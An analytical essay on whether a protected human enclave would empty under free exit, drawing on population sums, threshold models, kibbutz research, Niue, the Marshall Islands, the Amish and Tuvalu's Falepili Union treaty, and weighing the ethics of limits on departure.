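If every adult in an enclave knows how to leave and has the means to do so, the enclave might slowly empty. A protector that respected everyone's right to leave would then have ended the way of life it meant to protect. Whether this happens depends on how many people leave, how many children the rest have, whether leavers come back, and whether one departure prompts another.

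### How many have to stay

A few sums show how much each of these matters. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

Let G be the number of surviving children per adult, which is half the number per couple, and let r be the share of those children who stay long enough to raise children of their own. Each generation is then G × r times the size of the last. If couples have six surviving children (G = 3) and 85 per cent stay, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the one before, even though 15 per cent leave. If couples have two surviving children (G = 1) and 90 per cent stay, each generation is 10 per cent smaller, and after ten generations the population is about 35 per cent of its original size.

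The population holds steady when r, the share of each generation that stays, equals 1/G, where G is half the number of children per couple. A community with six children per couple could lose two thirds of every generation and not shrink. At 1.5 children per couple, a figure typical of many rich countries today, the population would fall to about 6 per cent of its starting size in ten generations even if nobody left, so locking people in would only slow the decline.

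The sums change if medicine inside the enclave is good enough that people do not die. If 0.1 per cent of residents leave for good each year, about 37 per cent of the original inhabitants remain after 1,000 years, compared with about one in 23,000 if 1 per cent leave each year. But one birth a year for every 1,000 residents would make up the 0.1 per cent loss, and even South Korea, which has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, had more than four per 1,000 in 2024.

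Residents also differ in how much they want to leave. Suppose half will never leave and the other half leave at 0.2 per cent a year. The enclave loses 0.1 per cent of its people in the first year, as before, but it still has 57 per cent of them after 1,000 years, because most of those willing to leave have already gone. Projecting the early losses forward would therefore overestimate departures. In other cases it could underestimate them, since someone who doesn't want to leave at ninety may want to at nine hundred.

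Return puts a floor under the losses. Let p be the share of residents who leave each year, and q the share of emigrants who come back. The numbers settle when arrivals equal departures, and at that point the share at home is:

q / (p + q)

If 1 per cent of residents leave each year and 0.5 per cent of those outside return, the share of people living in the enclave settles at one third, so it never empties even though people keep leaving.

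A right of return can also increase the early losses, because people are more willing to leave when they can come back. An enclave that forbids return and loses 0.1 per cent of its people each year would still have 82 per cent of them at home after 200 years. One that allows return, loses 1 per cent each year and gets back 0.5 per cent of its emigrants each year would have only 37 per cent. But the first enclave would keep shrinking, and after about 1,100 years it would fall below one third, the level at which the second would have settled long before.

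### When one departure prompts another

These sums treat each departure as a separate decision, but someone who would happily stay in a village of 100 may not want to stay in a village of 12. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled such interdependent choices by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he also listed migration as an application.

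In a village of 100 people, each person may have a threshold, the number of others who must leave before that person will. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one villager at each number, the villager with threshold 0 leaves first. The villager with threshold 1 then follows, then the villager with threshold 2, and so on until everyone has gone. If the second villager's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first villager would still leave, but nobody would have a threshold of 1, so the other 99 would stay. This change would raise the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

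In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has left so far, F(r) will have left by the next step, and departures stop at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people ended up acting until the standard deviation passed about 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. A protector that asked its residents how many neighbours they could bear to lose, and looked only at the average answer, could not tell whether a few residents would leave or nearly all of them.

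Chance also affects how many people leave. Suppose a protector fills many villages with 100 people each, picked at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. By Granovetter's calculation, 37 per cent of the villages will have nobody with a threshold of 0, so no one leaves. In another 14 per cent, one person leaves and nobody follows. Other villages may lose many people, even though their residents came from the same population.

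In the village that empties, 99 of the 100 people would have stayed if nobody else had gone. An empty enclave is therefore poor evidence that its people disliked living there. A full one is also poor evidence that they are content, since many of them may each be waiting for someone else to leave first. Granovetter likewise warned that it is hazardous to infer what the individuals in a crowd want from what the crowd does.

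The chain of 100 departures is easily broken, though. When Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave their friends' choices extra weight, the chain usually stopped after the first person. He also took thresholds as given and did not test the model on real migrants. His simple version leaves out births and does not let people change their minds. But he noted that such a process can run backwards, which in an enclave would mean that a few returning families led others to return.

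Many people leave a shrinking village because the school, shop or clinic has closed, so their thresholds for leaving depend partly on services that a protector could maintain. It could keep a school open for four pupils and a hospital open for forty patients, which would remove many of the reasons one departure leads to ten. But it could not give the four pupils enough human teammates for a football team.

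### Who left the kibbutzim

Granovetter guessed that the first people to migrate usually have more money and confidence than those who follow, and Hirschman similarly expected the most demanding members to leave first. The best evidence comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, communities that hold property in common and traditionally paid every member the same regardless of output. Members could leave whenever they liked.

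Economists would expect an enclave to struggle if its members are free to leave. The most able have a reason to go because they can earn more elsewhere, while people who expect to earn little have a reason to join. Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, tested both predictions by linking individuals' records in Israel's 1983 and 1995 censuses. People who left a kibbutz for a city had better economic prospects than the kibbutz population they came from, and people who joined a kibbutz had worse prospects than those who did not.

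Shared property kept many members from leaving. Stanford Magazine reports Abramitzky's explanation that those who left could take their skills but not their house or their share of the swimming pool. In an invented kibbutz, ten members could earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 in the city, but they share their earnings equally, so each receives 55. If the house and swimming pool are worth another 45 to each member, staying is worth 100 and nobody gains by leaving. If they are worth only 20, staying is worth 75, and the three best earners leave. The average income of the rest is then 40, which makes staying worth 60, so the member who could earn 70 leaves too. After one more departure the process stops, with half the members gone.

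Something like that fall in value happened in the late 1980s, when a financial crisis left many kibbutzim deep in debt. It hit some much harder than others, and *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) uses those differences to study the effect of wealth. Kibbutzim that stayed richer lost fewer members and kept their incomes more equal. Ideology also helped preserve equality. But people born on a kibbutz were less committed to its ideals than its founders had been, which is a bad sign for an enclave that relies on its founders' enthusiasm.

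The data on who left cover only 12 years, and a review of *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky's later book, advises care in generalizing from them to a longer period. About a century after the first kibbutz was founded, some 270 still existed, with more than 100,000 residents, although most had given up full equality.

If leavers had to give up their share of a protector's wealth, that wealth would give people a reason to stay, as a kibbutz's houses did. The other half of the mechanism, the loss of talented members, applies much less well. When a kibbutz lost an engineer, everyone else's income fell, but in an enclave that a protector supplies, nobody's living standard depends on what the neighbours earn. A talented human also could not expect a higher wage from a civilization of much faster minds. If its most able people left, the enclave would still lose their teaching, their company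 and their willingness to argue with the protector.

### Niue

Niue is a single raised coral island in the South Pacific. It governs itself in free association with New Zealand, which supplies economic aid and helps with defence if Niue asks. All Niueans are New Zealand citizens, and they may live in New Zealand whenever they like and return to Niue. New Zealand does not limit how many may come, whereas Australia has a quota for people moving from Tuvalu.

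Niue's population peaked at 5,194 in 1966, according to official figures from the Niue Statistics Office. It had halved to 2,531 by 1986, and was 1,611 in 2011. When Connell's *Niue* (2008) was published, more than three quarters of people born on the island lived overseas. *Niue* calls the population decline the largest of any independent state over 40 years. Connell attributes the continuing shift mainly to the relatives, schools and jobs that people have in New Zealand. The role of relatives fits the threshold model, since each family that moves makes the next move easier.

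Niueans became New Zealand citizens in 1949, but the island's population grew for the next 17 years. It fell most steeply after regular flights began at the start of the 1970s, and between 1971 and 1974 a fifth of the people on the island left. Permission to leave had done little to reduce the population until people had a practical way to use it.

Then the decline nearly stopped. The population was 1,625 in 2006, 1,719 in 2017 and 1,681 in November 2022, according to the Niue Statistics Office's *2022 Niue Census of Population and Housing Report*. People are still leaving. With about 26 births and 11 deaths a year, the population should have grown by around 85 between the last two counts. Instead it fell by 38, which suggests that about 20 more people left each year than arrived. (The report's own table shows a small net inflow for this period, which does not fit its figures for births and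 deaths.) Women on Niue have 2.94 children on average, which roughly makes up for the departures.

Niue's remaining population includes few people in their early twenties, and about half of its dwellings are unoccupied. Niue Statistics Office's *Niue Census of Population and Housing, November 2022 Preliminary Report* lists 170 people aged 10 to 14 but only 66 aged 20 to 24. There were 94 children and retired people for every 100 of working age. Enumerators visited 1,053 dwellings, found people living in 525, and judged 217 derelict. In the village of Mutalau, 51 of 103 houses were ruins.

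A New Zealand parliamentary report of 2010, quoted in the Taipei Times (2011), described a "vicious cycle" in which economic trouble drives people away and their absence makes the trouble worse. Yet Connell (2007), in *At the end of the world*, found that Niue had kept an effective health workforce, partly because of aid, and had suffered less from the loss of nurses and doctors than some other Pacific states. A protector could do far more than New Zealand to keep a small population supplied, so an enclave might remain a decent place to live even with too few people to sustain an unaided village.

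Niue's government has tried for decades to bring people back. It has offered jobs, loans to renovate family homes, and three-month visits for young Niueans born in New Zealand. Diaspora for Development's *Diaspora engagement mapping Niue* (2020) reports that the housing and employment schemes had little effect. In 2018 Niue's premier complained about a New Zealand pension rule that required people to spend their last working years in New Zealand, by which time many had settled there for good. With under a quarter of Niue-born people living at home, the formula for return would imply, if the flows in each direction were steady, that residents leave at more than three times the rate at which emigrants come back.

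In New Zealand's 2023 census, 34,944 people identified as Niuean, about 21 for every person living on Niue, according to Stats NZ's *Pacific Peoples ethnicities in Aotearoa New Zealand*. Most were born in New Zealand. Only 11 per cent can speak Niuean, according to Figure.NZ's *Pacific people in New Zealand who can speak Niuean*, which uses the same census. Broadly, free departure has left the Niuean people numerous, while the island and the language have declined.

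### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands, a chain of low atolls between Hawaii and Australia, have a similar arrangement with a much larger power. Under a Compact of Free Association that took effect in 1986, the United States is responsible for their defence, and Marshallese citizens may live and work in the United States without a visa.

As on Niue, the population kept growing for years after people gained this freedom. The *RMI 2011 Census Summary Report on Population and Housing* (Office of the President, Republic of the Marshall Islands, 2012) shows a rise from 50,840 in 1999 to 53,158 in 2011. Growth was slow for a country with so many births because people had already begun to leave in large numbers. RNZ's *Marshall Islands national census nears completion* cites a net loss to migration of more than 11,000 people between 2000 and 2009, which births more than offset.

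The Marshall Islands' 2021 census counted 42,418 people, 20 per cent fewer than in 2011 and the first large decline in a century of counts. Every inhabited atoll and island lost people except Lib, which gained one. The Pacific Community's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2021 Census on Population and Housing* (2024) estimates that there were 9,208 births and 3,280 deaths over the decade, but a net emigration of 16,773 people aged ten or over.

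The analysts calculated the last figure by taking each age group counted in 2011, working out how many should still have been alive in 2021, and subtracting the number census takers found. About 11,000 people should have been in their twenties in 2021, but census takers counted only about 6,200, which means some 43 per cent of that generation had gone.

This method counts anyone the 2021 census missed as an emigrant. According to one passage of the analysis, checks ruled out an undercount, but according to another there may have been one, because the counting took more than a year. American figures offer an independent check. About 16,300 Marshallese lived in the United States in 2010, and about 27,700 aged ten or over lived there in 2021. Nearly all of the latter were alive in 2010, so around 11,500 must have arrived in between. That leaves about 5,000 of the missing people unexplained.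 Some may have moved to other countries, or American surveys may have missed them, but if all of them were still on the islands, the population fell by roughly a tenth rather than a fifth, which would still be a severe loss for one decade.

Incomes on the islands were rising throughout. The Economic Policy, Planning and Statistics Office's *RMI 2021 Census on Population and Housing* reports that average household income in rural areas rose from under $5,000 a year to about $20,000. But the national median household income was only $9,600, compared with about $70,800 in the United States, and more than half of households had worried about getting enough food. Rising incomes did not keep people at home while they were still much poorer than people in the country they could move to.

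### The Amish

The Amish live in the same country to which the Marshallese are moving, and their numbers are growing fast. There were about 6,000 Amish around 1900. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated that North America had about 178,000 in 2000 and about 411,000 in 2025. At that pace, their population doubles roughly every 21 years.

Hardly any of the growth comes from converts. Amish couples typically have six or seven children, and Kraybill and other scholars estimate that about 85 per cent or more of those children eventually join the church. These figures are close to those in the first sum above, where G was 3 and r was 0.85. A population that grows 2.55-fold each generation would match the Young Center's estimates if a generation lasts about 28 years, which is plausible for a group that marries young but has children over many years.

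Amish children can leave more easily than almost anyone else in these comparisons. The nearest town may be a short buggy ride away, they speak English, and they need no permit. Their short schooling probably keeps some of them from leaving. But the Amish case refutes the idea that a community must decline if it lives beside a richer and more powerful society and lets its young adults leave.

Strictness does not seem to drive people out either. In Holmes County, Ohio, where several Amish groups with different rules live side by side, the stricter groups have generally kept a larger share of their children than the more permissive ones. This could be because a demanding way of life makes people more committed to it, or because the stricter groups prepare their children less well for any other life. Retention figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

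### Why the islands shrank and the Amish grew

| | Children per woman | Share of young people who stay | Change in population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amish | About six or seven | About 85 per cent or more | More than doubled, 2000 to 2025 |
| Marshall Islands | 2.8 | About 57 per cent of those in their twenties by 2021 | Down 20 per cent, 2011 to 2021 |
| Niue | 2.9 | No direct figure | Down 68 per cent, 1966 to 2022, but almost level since 2006 |

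The Amish have more children than the Marshallese and keep more of them, and either difference alone would be enough to reverse the Marshallese decline. The Marshallese rate of 2.8 children per woman comes to about 1.3 surviving children per adult. If 57 per cent of them stay, each generation is about three quarters the size of the last, or perhaps closer to nine tenths if the census missed many people. Each generation would be about 1.7 times the size of the last if the Marshallese had families as large as the Amish but left at the same rate, and about 1.1 times if they kept their own family size but left at the Amish rate. These estimates are rough because some people leave after their twenties and some come back. They still show that a community with modest birth rates needs to keep about three quarters of its children to avoid shrinking, while one with very large families can lose most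 of them without shrinking.

The contrast in retention is harder to explain. Income must be part of it, since a Marshallese family can multiply its earnings by moving to Arkansas, whereas many Amish families own farms or workshops that already do well by local standards. Belief is probably the other large part. An Amish teenager who leaves gives up a way of life that her parents taught her is the path to salvation, while a Niuean who moves to Auckland can keep her church and most of her relatives, and nobody thinks she has done wrong.

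A right of return explains very little here, because all of these people have one in some form but differ in whether they want to use it. Islanders may go home whenever they like, and an Amish person who has left can usually come back by confessing and accepting the church's rules.

Belief may also grow stronger or weaker over the generations. A community should get better at keeping its children if the least committed leave in each generation and the rest pass on their attachment. But if attachment is strongest in those who chose the place for themselves, retention should fall, as it did on the kibbutzim. The Amish have lasted for about 300 years in America, so the first effect can evidently outweigh the second, at least where parents work hard to pass on their attachment.

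### How close these places are to an enclave

Niue and the Marshall Islands resemble an enclave most closely in their politics. Each has a small population supported by a much stronger power, which lets the islanders move to its territory and go home again. If only this resemblance mattered, the outlook for an enclave would be poor. Little would seem to happen for a few decades, then young adults would leave rapidly, and a small population might persist with outside help.

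But people left these islands for reasons that a good enclave might not give them. Islanders move for wages, hospitals, secondary schools and universities. A protector could supply medicine and schooling at home, and humans might earn little or nothing outside. Nobody would worry about food, as some Marshallese do, in an enclave where everyone lives comfortably. Life outside would also be far stranger than life in Auckland. A Niuean who moves there finds other humans, including many relatives, while the first person to leave an enclave might find nobody she could talk to as an equal. Later emigrants would find the earlier ones there, so departures could start much more slowly than they did on Niue and then speed up.

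However, an advanced civilization might offer something no wage can match. If people in the enclave still die at ninety, while those who upload or enhance themselves can expect to live for thousands of years, the difference is not comparable to the wage gap between Majuro and Honolulu. Many people who would never leave for money might leave to avoid dying.

The Amish are the better comparison for an enclave that people value for its own sake. Most of them have stayed, although they do without much that their neighbours have. But an Amish man who refuses a car gives up far less than someone who refuses centuries of life, and he expects a far better life after death than anything his neighbours can offer. A secular enclave could not promise its children an afterlife. It would need another reason for staying that they could believe, and the kibbutzim found their secular ideal hard to pass on.

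The kibbutzim resemble an enclave economically, because members had few private savings to take with them and lost their homes if they left. Their experience suggests that comfort alone could keep people in an enclave, and that they might suddenly leave if it ended.

All of this evidence covers a short period compared with the life of an enclave. Niue's official series covers about 120 years, and the study of kibbutz leavers covers 12. A loss of 0.1 per cent a year would hardly be noticeable over a lifetime, but over a thousand years it would remove most of a population whose members did not die.

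The age at which people leave could matter as much as the number who go. In the Marshall Islands, people in their twenties in 2021 were the most likely to have left, and about three quarters of the net emigrants were under 40. Emigrants that young will have many of their children abroad. If people left an enclave mainly to live longer, the old would have the most to gain and the least to give up, since they might soon die anyway and would already have raised their families. An enclave whose residents all left at eighty need not shrink, because they would leave children behind. But it would have few grandparents, and its young people would grow up knowing that everyone who reached eighty had chosen to leave.

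## Whether departure may be limited to keep an enclave alive

An enclave that empties because its people freely choose to leave has not obviously failed anyone, since those who left are presumably where they want to be. A protector or residents' government that wanted to slow the departures would have to show that they cause someone a loss serious enough to justify restricting other people's freedom to leave.

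### Who loses when an enclave empties

The people who stay have the most obvious complaint about departures. An enclave of forty people cannot sustain a theatre or a contested election, however well the protector supplies it, and its members have little choice of whom to marry. An actress who has spent twenty years building a theatre company loses it when her audience leaves, even though nobody has taken anything she owned.

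Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to think such losses are serious. Scheffler imagines that all humans become infertile, so everyone now alive lives a full life but nobody is born after them. He expects many people would lose the motivation for cancer research and many other activities, because these depend on others continuing them. The last generation in an enclave would face a milder version of this. Their grandchildren might be flourishing outside, but would probably have no use for a dictionary of the village dialect.

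Harm to the unborn is harder to establish, because never existing does not seem to make the children who would have been born in the enclave worse off. But the emigrants' own children do lose something if the enclave empties. One of them might grow up wanting an ordinary human life and be allowed to live in the valley, but have no one to live there with. The emigrants lose this refuge too, because a right of return is worth little once nobody is left. People outside therefore have an interest in some humans staying, even if none of them wants to live there.

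A way of life might also have value apart from anyone who lives it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor came close to this view in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), where he defended Quebec's efforts to ensure that future generations would still identify as French speakers. Jürgen Habermas replied that nobody can protect a culture as conservationists protect a species, because its survival depends on whether the people who grow up in it choose to continue it. Guaranteeing its survival, he argued, would take away their freedom to reject it.

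Habermas has the stronger argument about compulsion, but his reply does not show that nothing of value is lost when a way of life ends. People can mourn a dead language without believing that someone should have forced its last speakers' children to use it. That value can justify spending money and effort on preserving a way of life, but it is much harder to see how it could oblige a particular woman to spend her life on it.

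An individualist will add that a community has no claim on members who wish to go. The actress's audience kept her company by choice and were free to stop. A man whose wife leaves him may lose more than anyone in an emptying enclave, yet few people think he is entitled to lock her in. This argument is convincing in most cases where one person leaves, but not when that person is a surgeon in the middle of an operation or the father of a small child.

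The objection to limiting departure is less convincing when one departure prompts others. In Granovetter's village of 100, the 99 people who followed the first leaver might all have welcomed a limit. An individualist can accept such a limit if each villager agrees to it separately. Eighty villagers could each promise to stay for five years if at least 79 others do the same, and put down a deposit that they lose if they leave early. The promise takes effect only if enough people will stay to make the village worth living in, and it does not bind the twenty who never signed.

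### Brock and Blake on people a country needs

The political philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake disagree about compulsory limits on departure in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). Their main concern is poor countries that train doctors and nurses at public expense and then lose them to rich countries.

Brock argues that such a country may require graduates to work there for a short period before they emigrate, or tax them for a time afterwards. Her argument requires that the government be legitimate and do what it can with the money it has, and that the skills be so scarce that losing them leaves people without basic services. The state must also have helped pay for the training and told students what it would expect in return, and staying a little longer must not burden them unreasonably. Under those conditions, she thinks, graduates who leave at once fail to do their share for the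 people who supported them.

Blake agrees that patients without a doctor suffer an injustice, but denies that their government may correct it by making the doctor stay. A state may coerce people because they live under its laws and it protects them in return. Someone who emigrates is ending that relationship, and the state may not use its power to prolong it. Malawi may not draft a doctor from Norway, however badly it needs one, and on Blake's reasoning a Malawian doctor who wants to become an outsider has a similar claim to be left alone. He allows a state to enforce a fair contract, such as a scholarship in return for service, but is wary of contracts signed by people who are young or have no real alternative.

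Brock's premises mostly fail in a well-supplied enclave. Nobody goes untreated when a surgeon leaves, because the protector has the means to treat her patients. If it also paid for her training, she owes a debt to a creditor that doesn't need repayment. Brock's argument has more force where residents run their own clinics and want the protector only for defence. But the protector could still fill the gap while someone else trained, so the case for making the surgeon wait would rest on her neighbours' wish to do without its help. That wish deserves respect, but it is a much weaker reason for coercion than untreated illness.

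Blake's argument applies easily to a human government inside the enclave, whose authority over a resident ends when she moves out. It applies less well to a protector that also governs the outside, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would, because that protector still rules her after she leaves. But this hardly strengthens the case for holding her back, since the protector can later collect whatever she owes it, wherever she lives.

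### What Article 12 permits

International law already limits when a state may keep people in. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this freedom only by law. The restriction must be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others, and consistent with the Covenant's other rights. The article also forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of the right to enter their own country.

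The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in General Comment No. 27 (1999) that restrictions must also be proportionate and the least intrusive means available, and must never be so broad that they negate the right. Canada's pass system would have failed the first requirement because no law authorized it.

Maintaining the population is not a permitted ground for restricting departure. To stop people leaving, a government would have to argue that departures infringe the rights of those who stay. That argument might succeed for a surgeon whose patients would die before a replacement arrived, but the actress has no right to an audience. A fixed term of service would be easier to defend. In 1994 the committee accepted Finland's refusal to issue a passport to Lauri Peltonen, a young Finn living in Sweden who had not done his military service. That decision gives Brock's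 proposal some legal support, though national security covers an army's needs but not a clinic's.

The Covenant also lets states suspend some rights, including the right to leave, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. These powers are for temporary crises, so a population that shrinks over three centuries would not qualify, even if the enclave could claim that its survival was under threat. Ratifying the Covenant also does not guarantee compliance, as East Germany showed by keeping the Berlin Wall after it ratified in 1973.

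### The Falepili Union

The government of Tuvalu has asked for a limit on its citizens' departure as part of a treaty in which Australia, a stronger country, offers both protection and a way to leave. Tuvalu consists of nine coral atolls between Australia and Hawaii. Its highest point is about six metres above the sea, and it had 10,643 residents at its 2022 census. Tuvalu's prime minister proposed the arrangement in August 2023, according to the *Explanatory memorandum* from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. The two governments signed the treaty that November, and it took effect on 28 August 2024. It is called the Falepili Union, after a Tuvaluan word for neighbours whose houses stand close together.

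Under DFAT's *Treaty text Falepili Union*, Australia must help Tuvalu, if asked, after a major natural disaster, in an international health emergency or against military aggression. Both countries recognize that Tuvalu will remain a state however far the sea rises, and commit to helping its people stay in their homes. In return, Tuvalu must obtain Australia's agreement to any security or defence arrangement with anyone else, including on policing, cyber security, ports, telecommunications and energy.

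Critics told an Australian parliamentary committee that this clause gave Australia a "veto power" over Tuvalu's security, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union*. In their memorandum, which is not legally binding, the two foreign ministers answered that Tuvalu needs no permission to start talking to other partners, and that the clause does not stop others from supporting schools or buying fishing licences.

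Neither Australia nor Tuvalu may take a dispute over the treaty to a court or any other third party. Either may suspend its obligations during a dispute, or end the treaty on twelve months' notice. Australia could therefore withdraw its protection and stop granting new visas within a year, and Tuvalu could not challenge this in court. But Tuvalu can also withdraw and regain full control of its security dealings. Residents of an enclave might be unable to withdraw from their arrangement as a group, even if each of them were free to leave.

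Australia offers Tuvaluans up to 280 visas a year, including those for spouses and dependent children. A random ballot chooses among adults who register. They need no job offer, and neither old age nor disability rules them out. The visa gives them permanent residence and access to public health care and subsidized education, and they may later apply for citizenship. They can also travel back and forth for life, whereas other permanent residents normally have unlimited travel for only five years, according to SBS News' *Half of this country wants to move to Australia*. Registration costs A$25 and the visa A$200. On the figures in Devpolicy Blog's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025), that is about three weeks' consumption for the median Tuvaluan, not counting airfares.

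Tuvalu itself asked for the cap. McKay's *Tuvalu downplays claims its citizens want out* reports that Simon Kofe, a Tuvaluan minister, said his government wanted to avoid a brain drain that would damage public services. The two governments can change the number each year by agreement. The ballot also reduces the risk that the most able people leave first, because a teacher has the same chance as a fisherman and neither has to persuade a foreign employer to hire them.

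The first ballot ran from 16 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 8,750 registrations, equal to 82 per cent of the resident population. That figure greatly overstates the wish to leave, because it includes family members, and spouses could each register and list the same children. Citizens already living in New Zealand or Australia could also enter, and Kofe thought many people only wanted easier travel. McAdam (2026), in *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements*, points out that registering is cheap and doesn't commit anyone to leaving, so the ballot mainly shows that people want to keep the option open.

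Early departures fit that reading, though they do not prove it. Australia had issued 86 per cent of the first year's visas, or about 240, by the end of March 2026, according to Devpolicy Blog (2026). But the Australian High Commission's *The Falepili Mobility Pathway visa ballot reopens for Tuvaluans* (2026) reported in mid-April that only "more than 100" people had moved. Some of the other visa holders were probably still preparing to move.

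Australia eventually filled all 280 places, 89 with main applicants and 191 with their relatives, according to official figures reported by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *11 bin kişi başka ülkeye göç etmek için sıraya girdi*. The second ballot, in May 2026, offered another 280 places and drew registrations covering 11,225 people. That is more than Tuvalu's entire estimated population of 9,420, a figure given in *Tuvalu's national labour migration policy ten years on* (Bedford, 2026).

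Researchers warned the Australian committee that the population would be shrinking by 2030 if a net 200 people left each year, and that having too few people would put self-determination at risk. Prime Minister Feleti Teo expects most Tuvaluans to stay. Australian briefing papers, in DFAT's *Falepili Mobility Pathway* (2026), quote him as saying that the scheme is "not just about one way traffic". A witness from a research centre on statelessness instead saw it as a permanent way out for people whose opportunities at home are disappearing. Too few people have settled in Australia so far to tell how many will go back.

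The cap does not breach Article 12, because Tuvaluans may leave Tuvalu whenever another country will admit them. About 6,500 live in New Zealand, and Australia has set aside 100 further places for them in 2026–27 under a separate visa, according to Devpolicy Blog's *A fairer Pacific migration system starts with Kiribati*. But a government that asks a likely destination to admit fewer people has limited departure, even if it keeps its own border open. If only one civilization lay outside an enclave, an entry quota there would have the same effect as a ban on leaving for everyone above the quota.

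### Comparing the limits

| Measure | Effect on the drain | Cost to the person leaving | When it becomes captivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period | Postpones departures and stops those of people who change their minds | Time | When the wait outlasts the person's life or chance to go |
| Quota | Caps the yearly loss | A wait of unknown length | When someone could go but never gets a place |
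| Exit tax | Deters people who cannot or will not pay | Money or service | When people must pay before leaving and cannot |
| Support for those who stay | Removes reasons to leave that come from decline at home | None | Not by itself |
| Right of return | Raises early departures but brings some people back | None | Never, though refusing it can keep people in |
| A copy that stays | Keeps the headcount level | None for the emigrant, but the other copy loses the wish to go | When the other copy still wants to go and may not |

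A waiting period does little to reduce a steady flow of departures. If 100 people apply every year and each has to wait a year, nobody leaves in the first year, and about 100 leave in every year after that. A waiting period is most useful against chains of departures. In Granovetter's village, a year's notice would stretch the emptying over a century, which leaves time for births and returns. This works only if people decide to leave once their neighbours have gone, not when they hear that their neighbours have applied. The wait is also much harder on some people than on others. A woman of thirty who wants to upload can easily wait a year, but a woman with six months to live cannot, so a decent rule would exempt her.

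How a quota's places are shared out can greatly affect how long people wait. Suppose 8,750 people really wanted Tuvalu's 280 places every year, newcomers replaced the winners, and a lottery gave everyone an equal chance. After 31 years, more than a third of the original applicants would still be waiting. A queue with the same number of departures each year would have cleared all of them by about then. A lottery treats everyone alike on the day of the draw, but only a queue can give each person a departure date. A quota is easiest to defend when that date falls well within the applicant's lifetime.

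The timing of an exit tax matters as much as its size, because a bill due before departure can trap a poor person. In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for the cost of their degrees, which for some came to many years' salary. The charge fell mainly on Jews who hoped to move to Israel, and under American pressure the government largely stopped collecting it the next year. Also in the 1970s, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a surtax of about a tenth on what skilled emigrants earned abroad, for a limited number of years, so it would fall only on people who had already left and were earning.

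Money might be of little use to the people left in an enclave, but emigrants could compensate them with lessons and visits. Emigrants have some reason to agree, since they benefit from having a human society to go back to. However, teaching at human speed could take up a great deal of a much faster mind's time.

Support for those who stay is the easiest measure to justify because it restrains nobody. Australia committed A$47 million in aid to Tuvalu for 2025–26, and by August 2026 a coastal project there had built more than seven hectares of raised land. But this kind of help keeps only people who would otherwise leave because home is getting worse, so better schools will not keep someone who wants to leave in order to live for a thousand years.

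A community worried about its survival may try to shut out people who have left. Canada's Indian Act once took Indian status away from women who married men without it. When Sandra Lovelace's marriage ended, she had no legal right to return to live on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, where she had grown up. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because excluding her was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. An enclave short of people would have an even weaker case for refusing someone who returned largely unchanged.

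### The copy that stays

Of all these measures, only Moravec's proposal to leave an altered copy of each emigrant on Earth could completely prevent departures from shrinking the enclave's population. If a teacher with children left, her children would still have a mother who remembered them, and the school would still have its teacher.

The arrangement works only because of the alteration. Without it, the person at home would still want to leave, as Ruth did. Even if a clinic had sent out ten copies of Ruth, the woman at home would still be asking to go.

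The effects of altering people would build up. If residents did not die, and 1 per cent of those still unaltered chose to be altered each year, 63 per cent of the population would be altered after a century. The population would be as large as before, but many of the most restless residents, probably including the enclave's best critics, would have become contented versions of themselves. If the purpose was to preserve a human way of life, population size would be a poor measure of success.

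A plan without the alteration might suit someone who was torn. She could agree before the scan that each of the resulting people would accept the place where she woke up, and some people would keep that agreement. But anyone who found she could not keep it would have to be free to leave, and the enclave would then still be one person short.

### Who sets the limit

A one-year wait before departure is easier to accept when residents vote for it than when the protector announces it. Residents who adopt a limit live under it themselves, know what they are trying to save, and can repeal it if it works badly. A protector might have other reasons for wanting the enclave to survive, and residents could not vote the protector out.

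But a majority can also hold people captive. If 9,000 residents vote to close the gate, the other 1,000 are as confined as they would be by the protector's order. Closing the gate burdens only people who want to leave, and they may always be in the minority. A vote is therefore a much stronger justification for limits that any resident might one day face, such as a short wait or a modest tax, than for a ban, which people who never mean to leave can support without giving anything up. The villagers' signed promise avoids this problem because it binds only those who made it.

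Tuvalu's cap is partly self-imposed, because Tuvalu's own government asked for it. The cap is also renewed each year, so a mistake need not last. But the governments negotiated in confidence, and Australia held no public consultation before announcing the treaty. Taukiei Kitara, a researcher at Griffith University, told the Australian committee that Tuvaluans "don't understand what the Falepili treaty is". The two governments had promised consultation before the treaty took effect, but they had already signed it by the time that consultation was due.

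If residents of an enclave voted to limit departure, they would probably need the protector to enforce the limit, and the protector could refuse. It could administer the villagers' deposits and collect taxes from emigrants, but refuse to stop anyone from leaving. If the protector has its own reasons for wanting the enclave to survive, it can offer residents more to stay and let anyone who still wants to leave do so.
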